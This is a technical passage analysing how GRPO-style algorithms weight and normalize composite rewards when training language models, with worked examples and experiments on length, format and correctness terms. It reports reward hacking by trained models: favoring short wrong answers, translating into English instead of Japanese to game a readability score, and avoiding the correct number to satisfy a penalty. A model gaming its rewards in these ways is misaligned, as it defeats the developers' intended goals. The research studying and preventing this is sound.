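S² = w₁²s₁² + w₂²s₂² + 2w₁w₂ · Cov(r₁, r₂)

Positive correlation between two terms raises S and so shrinks both effective weights, while negative correlation lowers S and increases them. For example, consider a group of eight answers, four of them correct. If the correct answers are also the only tidy ones, S is 0.5 and the contributions are ±0.8 for correctness and ±0.2 for format. If they are the only untidy ones, S is 0.3, and the contributions grow to ±1.33 and ±0.33, with opposite signs for each answer. The ratio is 4:1 in both cases.

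Hu and colleagues worry that a term on a large scale can dominate this denominator. In their three-reward illustration, one reward supplies 91% of the total variance, though it is only weakly correlated with the other two. But the denominator is the same for every term, so dominating it does not by itself change the relative weights in a group. A large-scale term influences the ranking through the numerator, as in Ichihara and colleagues' theorem. Its effect on the denominator changes how much that group counts in the batch. The vanishing 4:1 ratio in the table is the extreme case, in which one term supplies all the variance in one group and the other term supplies all of it in another.

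### Different rewards, same advantage

Liu and colleagues illustrate the loss of information with a smaller example. Two rollouts each receive two pass-or-fail rewards with equal weights, so each total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same pair, and so do totals of 1 and 2. A rollout that satisfies both terms next to one that satisfies neither is reinforced no more than a rollout that satisfies just one. (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1. The version that divides by n gives ±1. The choice rescales all groups of the same size equally, so it does not affect the balance between terms.)

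The effect is most extreme with two rollouts, where dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes. In larger groups, the division preserves the relative distances between rewards but still removes their overall scale. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The GRPO formula gives both groups advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22.

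Adding the terms also discards information about which term earned the reward. With equal weights, a correct but untidy answer and a wrong but tidy answer both score 1 and get the same advantage. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper about training models to write image captions, proves more generally that the update depends only on the totals once the rewards have been added. This is not obviously a defect, because a designer who weights two terms equally has declared these two answers equally good, and under weights of 0.8 and 0.2 they do not tie. The loss of scale between groups is harder to defend because it contradicts the weights that the designer chose.

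Normalizing each term before adding preserves some of these distinctions. In the example with two rollouts, totals of 0 and 1 still give ±0.71, while totals of 0 and 2 now give ±1.41. However, two equally weighted pass-or-fail terms cancel whenever their scores add up to 1 in every rollout, because the normalized scores on one term are the negatives of those on the other. Liu and colleagues claim that separate normalization would produce nonzero advantages for three rollouts that score 1, 1, 0 on one term and 0, 0, 1 on the other, but with equal weights these advantages are all zero.

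Liu and colleagues also count how many different sets of advantages each method can produce, and find that leaving out the division by the standard deviation adds only a few. A method with a larger count preserves more distinctions, but does not necessarily give them the right size. In the three groups of eight, leaving out that division is enough to restore the intended proportions.

### Leaving out the division

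In Dr. GRPO, the advantage is just the reward minus the group mean. The contributions in the three groups become ±0.1 for format in the all-wrong group, ±0.4 for correctness in the all-formatted group, and ±0.4 for correctness and ±0.1 for format in the mixed group. The nominal 4:1 ratio of correctness to format holds across the whole batch, and halving a term's weight halves its contribution in every group.

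Bay and Yearick prove an identity that shows what the division does to the size of an update. Suppose that k of n rollouts pass a pass-or-fail reward. Let u₊ be the average gradient of the log-probability of the rollouts that pass, and u₋ the average for those that fail. The GRPO update for that prompt is then exactly

g = s · (u₊ − u₋), with s = √(k(n − k)) / n

The direction points from the failures toward the successes, and s is the group's standard deviation. Passing rollouts have an advantage of (n − k)/(ns) and failing ones have −k/(ns), so averaging over the group gives the direction a factor of k(n − k)/(n²s), which equals s. Without the division by s, the factor is s².

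When only one term of a composite varies within a group, the identity gives a factor of sₖ for GRPO and wₖsₖ² for Dr. GRPO. The GRPO factor is 0.5 in both the all-wrong and all-formatted groups. The Dr. GRPO factors are 0.05 and 0.20, respectively, which restores the 4:1 ratio of the weights. How far the parameters move also depends on the length of the gradient difference u₊ − u₋, which may be greater for one term than for the other.

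The identity also shows that the division can help a hard term. If correctness is the only reward, a group with one correct answer out of eight has 66% of the influence of an evenly split group under GRPO, but only 44% under Dr. GRPO. The division favors rare successes over common ones. In a composite reward, however, it favors small differences in format even more.

A designer who leaves out the division has to account for the terms' raw scales. Liu and colleagues scored tool calls from −3 to 3 for correctness and from 0 to 1 for format. At equal weights, the difference between the worst and best tool call counts six times as much as the difference between bad and good format. Similarly, a judge that scores from 0 to 10 has ten times the influence of one that gives the same verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1. A term's actual influence still depends on how much of its range the model's responses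 cover.

An intermediate option subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *SeeUPO* (2026) notes that a batch-level divisor is the same for every sample, while a group-level divisor varies from prompt to prompt. At the start of the example, the batch standard deviation would be about 0.14, giving advantages of ±0.72 in the all-wrong group and ±2.87 in the all-formatted group, again a ratio of 4:1. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of techniques for training reasoning models, found this combination more robust, but *Magistral* (2025), which describes a reasoning model by the company Mistral, reports no significant difference between normalization methods.

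Grader noise is another reason to avoid dividing by a small spread. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as a true value plus random noise, and concludes that the division helps when rewards are reliable but hurts when they are noisy and close together. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the normalized gradient's error that is inversely proportional to the reward variance. Suppose a composite also contains a score from a language-model judge, and eight rollouts are equally wrong, equally tidy and equally good in the judge's terms. If the judge's scores vary at random by 0.01, GRPO scales that noise up into advantages of ordinary size. Without the division, the noise stays at 0.01 times the judge's weight.

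### Normalizing each term first

Normalize-then-sum divides each term by its own spread and only then applies the weights:

Aᵢ = Σₖ wₖ · (rₖᵢ − mean(rₖ)) / sₖ

The effective weight is now wₖ/sₖ. GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses this formula and then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which rescales all groups equally. MO-GRPO uses the formula without weights. In the three groups of eight, the contributions before any batch-level division are ±0.2 for format in the all-wrong group, ±0.8 for correctness in the all-formatted group, and ±0.8 for correctness and ±0.2 for format in the mixed group. Each term keeps its nominal weight in all three groups, and changing a term's raw scale has no effect.

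The second theorem of Ichihara and colleagues gives the correlation between each reward term and the advantage under MO-GRPO without weights. If all K terms are uncorrelated, this correlation is 1/√K for each of them, so two terms each have a correlation of 0.71 no matter how much they vary. Two correlated terms also have equal correlations with the advantage, but three or more terms may not. If two of three terms are duplicates and the third is unrelated, the correlations are 0.89 for each duplicate and 0.45 for the third term. A grader with several overlapping format checks would therefore still favor format under MO-GRPO.

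Dividing by a term's own spread also makes rare outcomes count heavily. When seven of eight rollouts are well formatted, the mean is 0.875 and the spread is 0.33. Before weighting, the one failure gets −2.65 and each success gets +0.38. With a weight of 0.2, the failure contributes −0.53, compared with −0.2 for a badly formatted rollout in an evenly split group.

This can even reverse the designer's order of preference. Suppose the weights are 0.55 for correctness and 0.45 for format, so a correct but untidy answer (0.55) should beat a wrong but tidy one (0.45). In a group of eight answers, four are correct and only one, a correct one, is untidy. The untidy answer's advantage is 0.55 − 0.45 × 2.65 = −0.64, while each wrong answer gets −0.55 + 0.45 × 0.38 = −0.38. Training would penalize the untidy correct answer more than the wrong ones because bad format is rare in that group. With weights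 of 0.8 and 0.2, the order in this group would stay as intended.

This is how a nearly saturated term keeps its influence, and why Wang and colleagues reduce a term's weight as its average score approaches the maximum. The problem may be worse for continuous scores. If one term's scores in a group range only from 0.99 to 1.00, normalizing them separately gives those differences the term's full weight, even if they are noise. With sum-then-normalize, real differences in the other terms would usually outweigh them.

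Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, express this as a sensitivity: the change in the advantage when one rollout's score on term k changes slightly. Under normalize-then-sum it is

(wₖ/sₖ) · (1 − 1/n − Aₖ²/n)

where n is the group size and Aₖ is the rollout's normalized score on that term. The smaller the spread, the larger the first factor. The second factor is zero for a lone outlier, because a single failure among eight is already at −2.65, the lowest value that a group of eight allows.

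The proposed remedy, DVAO, makes each weight proportional to wₖsₖ, so that terms with little spread count less. This undoes the separate normalization, because multiplying a normalized score by its own spread returns the centered score. The resulting advantage is the centered total divided by the sum of all wₖsₖ. DVAO therefore differs from GRPO only in its denominator, which is never smaller and usually larger. The larger denominator shrinks advantages in mixed groups. When only one term varies, the denominators are equal, so DVAO does not restore the nominal weights, and the all-wrong group still gets advantages of ±1.

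CorrGRPO also keeps the centered total, but Hu and colleagues replace the covariances in the denominator with correlations. The denominator is then 1 if one term varies alone and √2 if two uncorrelated terms vary. This multiplies each group's GRPO gradient by a positive number, which changes its share of the batch but not its direction. GRPO loses the nominal weights when it sets these shares. The table compares the five methods on the three groups.

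| Method | All wrong: format | All formatted: correctness | Both vary: correctness and format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | ±1.00 | ±1.00 | ±0.97 and ±0.24 |
| Dr. GRPO | ±0.10 | ±0.40 | ±0.40 and ±0.10 |
| GDPO, before batch division | ±0.20 | ±0.80 | ±0.80 and ±0.20 |
| DVAO | ±1.00 | ±1.00 | ±0.80 and ±0.20 |
| CorrGRPO | ±0.10 | ±0.40 | ±0.28 and ±0.07 |

None of these methods can create a correctness signal in a group where all the answers are wrong. They only change how strongly the format reward affects the update from that group, so the difference in base rates remains. In the one-logit model, at the example's starting rates and with groups of eight, the logit for format moves about 8 times as fast as the logit for correctness under GRPO, 3 times as fast without the division by the total spread, and 2.2 times as fast under weighted normalize-then-sum. In this example, the division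 makes format's initial advantage between two and three times larger, but format would start ahead even without it.

With groups of unlimited size, the corresponding figures would be 3, 3 and 0.9, so only normalize-then-sum would let correctness start slightly ahead. Small groups prevent this partly because they limit how much a rare success can count. At the true success rate of 2%, a correct answer lies 7 standard deviations above the mean, but no rollout in a group of eight can lie more than 2.65 standard deviations above its group's mean. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for pass-or-fail rewards. If the true success rate is below 1/n, where n is the group size, a correct response in a group with both successes and failures gets a smaller normalized advantage on average than the true success rate would give it.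 Dividing by the group's standard deviation does not remove this bias, because that standard deviation comes from the same few rollouts.

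## Experiments that change the weight of the easy term or gate it

To find out whether an easy term is holding back a hard one, a developer can train the same model on the same data several times and change only how the easy term contributes to the reward. The developer can lower the easy term's weight or gate it, so that it counts only when the response also satisfies the hard term. Liu and colleagues tried both in the mathematics experiments of the GDPO paper.

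### A length limit against correctness

The experiments used versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Each run lasted 500 steps on about 40,000 competition-level problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. The correctness term was 1 if the final answer matched the reference. The length term was 1 if the response had at most 4,000 tokens, whether or not the answer was right. Both terms had weight 1, and each model was trained once with GRPO and once with GDPO.

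This limit was severe for the 7B model, which before training exceeded it in 86% of its responses on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, and in 26% on the easier MATH benchmark. In the training curves of the 1.5B model, the length reward reached its maximum within roughly the first 100 steps under both algorithms, and correctness dropped over the same period. Under GDPO, correctness then recovered and kept improving. Under GRPO, it recovered less well and began to fall again after about 400 steps, while the longest responses in each batch grew. The early drop occurred under both algorithms, so GRPO's normalization of the total reward cannot be the only cause.

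Liu and colleagues call length the easier reward, but the base rates do not clearly support this. Averaged over their five benchmarks, the untrained 7B model stayed within the length limit 46% of the time and answered correctly 68% of the time. The benchmarks allowed 32,000 tokens per response and training only 8,000, so correctness probably started lower in training. If the model also met the length limit less often than it answered correctly on the training problems, this run is evidence against the rule that base rates decide which term improves first. A better explanation might be that a model can meet a length limit on any problem by stopping sooner, while each additional correct answer requires solving another problem.

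The lasting loss of accuracy was mostly on AIME. After training with GRPO, AIME accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2% for the 7B model, from 63.7% to 54.6% for Qwen3-4B and from 29.8% to 23.1% for the 1.5B model. On the other four benchmarks, every model stayed within one percentage point of its starting accuracy or improved. This pattern would be expected if only the hardest problems need more than 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained no model on correctness alone. Doing so might have raised AIME accuracy above its starting point, so the length term may have reduced accuracy by more than these figures show.

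### Lowering the weight

To see whether a smaller weight would protect correctness, Liu and colleagues kept the correctness weight at 1 and trained the 7B model with length weights of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. They then repeated each run with a gated length reward. Each table cell gives accuracy on AIME, followed by the share of AIME responses over the limit. Before training, these figures were 55.4% and 85.6%.

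| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Without the gate, halving the length weight barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit. Only cutting the weight to 0.25 had a clear effect, and even then at least 95% of the model's AIME responses stayed short.

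The smaller weights may have had some effect. Under GRPO, AIME accuracy rose with every cut, from 50.2% to 53.3%. But that gain is small, less than the 3.3 percentage points that one AIME problem is worth, and average accuracy over the five benchmarks rose only from 68.3% to 68.8%. Liu and colleagues also give a single result for each setting, whereas they repeated their tool-calling runs five times.

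The weight canceling out of GRPO's advantage cannot be the main reason for the weak response. A weight cancels when its term is the only one that varies in a group. The setup would have kept such groups, because it filtered groups by the reward of the whole sequence and not by correctness, so cancellation may have contributed. But GDPO preserves the weights within each group, and its length violations responded about as weakly to the change in weight.

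A simpler explanation is that being short was still the better deal at the lower weights. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p_long when it writes at length and p_short when it stays within the limit. With a length weight of w, a long response earns p_long on average and a short one earns p_short + w. The short response earns more whenever

p_long − p_short < w

At a weight of 1, shortening a response practically always increases the expected reward. At 0.5, it does so unless it lowers the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points, and at 0.25 by more than 25. Shortening nearly all its responses lowered the 7B model's AIME accuracy by about five points overall, so even a weight of 0.25 was probably high enough to favor shortening on most problems. A lower weight also makes the model learn the length term more slowly, but 500 steps may have been long enough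 for that term to dominate anyway.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

The gated reward paid 1 only if the response was both correct and within 4,000 tokens. A short response then earns p_short × (1 + w) on average, while a long one still earns p_long. The short response earns more if

p_short / p_long > 1 / (1 + w)

The model now gains from brevity only if it keeps more than half of its accuracy at a weight of 1, or more than 80% at a weight of 0.25. Consider a hard problem that the model solves 20% of the time with a long response and 5% of the time with a short one. Without the gate and with a weight of 0.25, a short response earns 0.30 on average and a long one earns 0.20, so the reward favors giving up early. With the gate and a weight of 1, the short response earns 0.10 and the long one earns 0.20.

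The same difference appears within a single group. Suppose 14 of 16 rollouts are too long, and two of those 14 are correct. The other two rollouts are short but wrong. At a length weight of 0.25, each short wrong answer scores 0.25 against a group mean of 0.16, so training makes it more likely. With the gate, it scores zero, below the group mean. Under GRPO, no wrong answer can then get a positive advantage from these two terms, because zero is the lowest possible reward. If all 16 answers are wrong, the group produces no update.

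The gated runs largely behaved as this reasoning suggests. Correctness dipped only slightly at the start, then gradually recovered. At full weight, gating raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO. Because the model, data and algorithm stayed the same, the smaller early dip is good evidence that rewarding short wrong answers caused much of the original drop. Gating also made the weight more useful for controlling length. Under GRPO, the share of overlong AIME responses rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the weight fell. Under GDPO, nearly all of the change came between weights of 1.0 and 0.75.

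But gating the length reward was not always better than lowering its weight. With GRPO, an ungated length reward at weight 0.25 and a gated one at weight 1 both gave an AIME accuracy of 53.3%, but the ungated model exceeded the length limit in 4.9% of responses and the gated model in 29.2%. A developer who needs short responses above all might reasonably prefer the ungated reward. At weight 1, gating left GRPO's average accuracy over the five benchmarks unchanged at 68.3%. Combining the gate with a lower weight raised it to 70.6%.

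Gating leads to more violations because a model that cannot solve a problem earns nothing for being brief. It also means the easy term can be earned no more often than the hard one. In the example grader with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a gated format term would succeed at most 2% of the time, and 85% of groups of eight would produce no update. If the checker reads answers only from inside the required tags, the gated format term would duplicate the correctness term, and the developer might as well remove it. Gating also makes any mistake by the correctness checker affect both terms.

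### Why some gated rewards still fail

A gate protects against short wrong answers, but it does not protect long correct ones. With a gated bonus of w, a short correct answer scores 1 + w, a long correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. Some algebra shows that the long correct answer falls below the group mean whenever

w × (number of short correct answers) > number of wrong answers

At a weight of 1, this happens once short correct answers outnumber wrong ones, so the pressure is greatest on problems the model already solves. In groups where every answer is correct, GRPO cancels the weight.

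Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, report that accuracy collapsed despite such a gate. They trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of zero for wrong answers and between 0.8 and 1 for correct ones, depending on length, so a correct answer always scored far above a wrong one. Accuracy still began to fall after about 40 steps. The table below gives averages over five benchmarks and shows AIME 2024 separately.

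| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy | AIME accuracy | Tokens per AIME response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 74.1% | 15,326 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 82.3% | 72.7% | 15,154 |
| Length penalty, before the collapse | 81.9% | 71.9% | 9,266 |
| Length penalty, after the collapse | 68.5% | 32.1% | 2,037 |
| GRPO-λ | 83.4% | 74.4% | 8,714 |

The two length-penalty rows suggest that the problem was too much compression. The model could shorten its AIME responses by 40% with little loss of accuracy, but it lost more than half of its accuracy there when it shortened them by 87%. The reward did not limit the shortening, since a shorter correct answer always scored higher than a longer one.

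GRPO-λ, the remedy proposed by Dai and colleagues, ranks the groups in each batch by their share of correct answers and applies the length penalty only to the top 20%. The other groups receive an ordinary correctness reward. Accuracy remained stable for at least 100 steps, and the final model had higher average accuracy than one trained on correctness alone. The method limits how much of the batch can push the model toward shorter answers, but the weight still cancels in groups where every answer is correct, and the method tends to select those groups. Dai and colleagues also observed that response lengths collapsed quickly when the training data was too easy, as one would expect if groups of correct answers drive the problem, but they give no figures.

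Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, deal with groups of correct answers in the opposite way. They estimate the length at which the model is most accurate on each problem and penalize only correct answers that exceed it. They then choose the largest penalty coefficient that keeps every correct answer's advantage from going negative:

λ = share of wrong answers / (mean length reward − minimum length reward)

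Here the length reward is zero or negative. If no answers are wrong, λ is zero and the length penalty disappears. After training, the average accuracy of a 1.5B version of DeepSeek-R1 on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 60.7% to 61.9%, and its average response fell from 9,980 to 5,169 tokens. With a fixed coefficient of 0.001 per excess token, accuracy fell to 57.5% and the average response to 3,644 tokens.

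The fixed coefficient used for comparison penalized length heavily. A correct answer 1,000 tokens over the estimated best length scored zero, the same as a wrong answer, and a correct answer longer than that scored less than a wrong one. This could have happened often, since the model's responses started at nearly 10,000 tokens. The result shows that an oversized penalty can undo the benefit of a gate, but not that every fixed coefficient is harmful.

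Other gated length rewards have worked without such adjustments. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave correct answers a bonus that declined from the shortest to the longest correct answer in the group. They also cut some reasoning traces short during training and had the model answer immediately, so that training included more short attempts. For the 1.5B DeepSeek model, average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 58.9% to 63.3%, compared with 61.1% after training with DAPO, a GRPO variant without this length bonus. For the 7B model, the average rose from 74.5% to 75.2%, but DAPO reached 76.0%. Because Han's team changed the training samples as well as the reward, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bonus, but it does show that accuracy can hold steady or improve when training includes a gated length bonus.

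### Fifty rewards from an automated search

In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model write 50 rewards, whereas the studies above compare a few designed by hand. They added each of the 50 separately to the same three base rewards and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 500 steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Two of the base rewards checked format and were worth up to 5 points together, and the third checked the answer and was worth up to 3.

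The main measure was F1, which combines the accuracy of the answers the model gave with how often it gave one in a readable form. The base rewards alone produced an F1 of 0.609 and an accuracy of 43.8%. Three of the added rewards were disastrous:

| Added reward | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| +5 for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning, less for a correct answer with more | 0.059 | 3.0% |
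| +1 if the right answer does not appear in the reasoning, −1 if it does | 0.105 | 5.5% |
| +3 for reasoning of 100 to 400 characters, −1 otherwise | 0.172 | 9.4% |

These effects are very large for one added term, and every run included the answer-checking reward. The second reward conflicts with correctness, since a model that works out the right number usually writes it down. It was intended to stop the model from copying the answer into its reasoning, but the model learned to avoid the right number and then guess. The third reward penalized any solution that needed more than about 80 tokens.

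Ahmadi and colleagues attribute all three failures to strong penalties without a correctness gate. That explanation does not fit the first and worst reward, which was given only for correct answers. They say its brevity bonus dominated training before the model could solve problems, but the bonus could not have directly reinforced a wrong answer. A likelier explanation is that it reinforced very short correct answers so strongly that the model stopped reasoning and then got other problems wrong. After training, the model produced a readable answer 99% of the time, but 1,270 of 1,319 answers were wrong.

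The most successful reward awarded up to 3 points for writing at least three lines of reasoning, whether or not the answer was correct. F1 rose to 0.787 and accuracy to 64.9%. The runner-up, with an F1 of 0.786, depended only on whether the reasoning contained an arithmetic expression. Both are easy terms without a gate, and both did much better than the gated bonus for brevity. Ahmadi and colleagues found that correct responses had more lines than incorrect ones, 6.5 against 5.5 on average, and that more of those lines contained arithmetic, though a model could in principle collect the first reward by padding its reasoning with empty phrases.

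Some of the apparent gain may come from better formatting, because the strict accuracy measure counts any answer outside the required tags as wrong. One combination of three added rewards scored 58.5% under this rule and 67.7% when the evaluation accepted a number from anywhere in the response. Ahmadi and colleagues do not report the more lenient score for the base rewards. They also chose the best rewards using the same test questions as the reported results, which favors lucky runs. Neither problem could account for the three collapses.

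### When easy terms support the hard one

The helpful easy terms in this search differ from the harmful ones in how they relate to correctness. Writing out several steps helps a small model solve a word problem, and a 30-word limit leaves too little room for those steps. Length limits are a poor stand-in for format rewards because they take away tokens the model would use to reason, while a pair of tags uses almost none.

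Liu and colleagues tested an easy term that supports the hard one. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 coding problems with a reward for the share of tests passed and a gated length reward. In a second set of runs, they added an ungated reward for code that ran without errors. This term was easier by base rate, because before training about 65% of the model's programs ran without errors, averaged over four benchmarks, while the average share of tests passed was 38%. Code that crashes tends to fail its tests, so the two terms mostly reward the same thing.

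Under GRPO, adding the easy term cut the average share of faulty programs from 21% to 14%, while the share of tests passed rose from 60.9% to 61.9%. Under GDPO, faulty programs fell from 20% to 13%, and the share of tests passed fell from 63.4% to 62.0%. These are single runs, and the changes in tests passed are small and in opposite directions, so they show no consistent harm from an ungated easy term. They also don't rule out a modest harm under GDPO.

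Gating can also apply to the steps within a task. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to call software tools. The reward was 0.4 for choosing the right tool, plus 0.3 for the right argument names and 0.3 for the right argument values, but each step counted only if the earlier ones were correct. An additive reward can give credit for arguments that happen to match even when the model has called the wrong tool. A small reward for output format was not gated.

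The gated reward scored 72.2% on the API-Bank benchmark, compared with 65.3% for an additive reward and 64.8% for one given only for a fully correct call. All three runs also used a curriculum that selected training problems according to the model's rewards, so changing the reward changed the training data too. In the cleaner comparison without the curriculum, the scores were 66.7%, 64.3% and 60.5%, so gating beat adding by only about two points. The all-or-nothing reward came last both times, which suggests that credit for the easier steps helped as long as those steps led toward a correct call.

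### Changing the reward during training

A schedule changes the easy term's weight over the course of training, whereas a gate makes the term depend on the hard one within each response. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025), the source of the additive reward in that comparison, also tests rewards that shift emphasis from format to correctness during training. It concludes that such a shift helps models move smoothly from simple to complex behavior. Its main result, a 17% improvement over untrained models, comes from a reward with fixed scales, so it does not measure the benefit of the schedule.

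Lowering the format weight after the format term has saturated affects few updates. Lowering it earlier, while the two terms still compete, can make a difference, but it could also leave the model unable to produce the required format reliably.

Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that Moonshot AI described in 2025, used the opposite order. Its developers first trained without a length penalty and added one later, because preliminary experiments had shown that the penalty could slow early training. As Dai and colleagues describe it, the penalty rewards responses in the shorter half of the range of lengths for a prompt and penalizes those in the longer half, but a wrong answer can earn at most zero from this term. This gates the term only partly, since a long wrong answer still scores less than a short wrong one. When every answer in a group is wrong, the model can still learn to give shorter wrong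 answers, which is one reason to delay the penalty until the model solves more of the problems.

One schedule emphasizes an easy term, format, early in training, and the other emphasizes a different easy term, brevity, late. A tool call has to be readable before it can be correct, so learning the format early prepares the model for the harder task. Learning to be brief doesn't, and a model that learns it too early may never produce the longer solutions that a correctness reward could reinforce.

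## Experiments that change how the terms are normalized

A designer can also leave the reward alone and change how the training algorithm turns scores into advantages. Five research teams have proposed methods for this and tested them by training models. The methods differ in how they treat a term whose scores vary little within a group. MO-GRPO and GDPO scale up the differences between its scores, while DVAO keeps them small. SA-MRPO scales them up but discounts the term as it saturates, and CorrGRPO leaves the balance within each group unchanged.

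### A bandit with one very noisy reward

Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO, which divides each term by its own spread before adding, on a bandit with 50 actions. Each action had a randomly drawn true value, and each of three reward terms was that value plus noise, with a standard deviation of 10 for the first term, 1 for the second and 0.1 for the third. The second term also had a tenth of the first subtracted from it. Over five random seeds, with groups of eight, MO-GRPO found better actions faster than GRPO and Dr. GRPO, both of which improved the two less noisy terms slowly or not at all.

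The three terms did not really compete, however, because the same action was best for all of them. Their average values were the action's true value, 0.9 times that value, and the true value again. GRPO struggled because noise from the first term obscured the other two. At the start, the useful differences between actions were about a third as large as the noise in the summed reward. Dividing each term by its own spread made these differences more than twice as large as the noise. The bandit therefore shows how a noisy term with large values can obscure a precise one with small values, which is a different problem from reinforcement learning favoring an easy term over a hard one.

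### Readable Japanese without the Japanese

The translation experiment had a real conflict. Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into Japanese, with two equally weighted rewards. BLEURT is a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference translation, and jReadability estimates how easy a Japanese text is to read. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model, and training did not use its verdicts. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B:

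| Training | Translation quality (BLEURT) | Readability | Judged win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The model trained with GRPO raised its readability score by first avoiding difficult Japanese words and eventually not using Japanese characters at all. In one example, it answered a request for easily readable Japanese with a simplified English sentence. That sentence scored 0.99 on the readability formula and still scored 0.57 on BLEURT. MO-GRPO's Japanese version of the same passage scored 0.40 on readability and 0.69 on BLEURT.

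These scores add up to 1.56 for the English sentence and 1.09 for the Japanese one. The averages in the table show the same pattern, with a total of 1.50 for GRPO's model and 1.35 for MO-GRPO's. By the designer's own weights, GRPO therefore optimized the composite better. The composite rewarded English more than Japanese, much as the length reward in the mathematics experiments rewarded giving up early more than a long attempt.

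Two further tests support this reading. In the first, Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama to translate into Chinese with a similar pair of rewards. The share of outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7% under GRPO and 70.7% under Dr. GRPO, but fell to 5.6% under MO-GRPO. When they added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, the share dropped to 1.2% under GRPO and 0.6% under MO-GRPO. With the penalty, the judged win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5% for GRPO and from 71.7% to 74.0% for MO-GRPO, which reduced MO-GRPO's lead from 38.5 percentage points to 2.5.

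In the second test, Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older data, and kept those numbers fixed throughout training. This also prevented the hacking, and MO-GRPO did only slightly better. Dividing a reward by a fixed number is the same as changing its weight, so better initial weights would have worked about as well. They point out that the fixed method needs an extra pass over the data, and that reward statistics differ between types of text.

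Varying the group size also gives evidence about the cause. With GRPO, the Japanese model Sarashina's readability score rose from 0.77 to 0.87 as the group grew from two rollouts to six, while its BLEURT score fell from 0.67 to 0.64. Larger groups should have reduced this damage if it came from groups in which only the easy term varied. That mechanism probably contributed little, since both rewards here are continuous and vary in almost every group.

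Sarashina was also trained with and without the readability reward. Its BLEURT score rose from 0.66 to 0.70 after training with GRPO on BLEURT alone. Adding the readability reward lowered the score to 0.62 under GRPO but only to 0.69 under MO-GRPO.

The judged win rates are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-3B trained with MO-GRPO won 88.8% of its comparisons, although training left its BLEURT score unchanged and raised its readability by only 0.01. The judge must have preferred something that neither training reward measures well.

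The easier term also does not always have the larger spread. In an instruction-following test, the two rewards were a learned quality score, which tends to favor long answers, and a score for matching the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised Llama's quality score from 5.26 to 5.56, while the length score fell from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left both scores nearly unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right outcome for conflicting goals, but a developer who wanted better answers might call it a failure to learn.

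### Tool calls that were correct but badly formatted

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO by training two Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, using 4,000 examples, 100 steps and four rollouts per question. The format reward was 1 if the response contained every required field in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and was based on comparing the tool names, parameter names and parameter values with a reference. The table gives averages over five runs on BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark.

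| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, none | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO was slightly better than GRPO on both measures for both models. More surprisingly, without the division by the standard deviation (third row), the correctness reward rose as high during training as GDPO's and higher than GRPO's, but the format reward never improved. The 0% average means that all five runs ended with no correctly formatted responses.

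This result is evidence against a simple rule that the easiest term wins. Every run of the 1.5B model started from the same base rates and used the same two rewards, yet format rose by more than 70 percentage points with the division and vanished without it. A rule based only on each term's difficulty cannot predict both outcomes, however one defines "easy."

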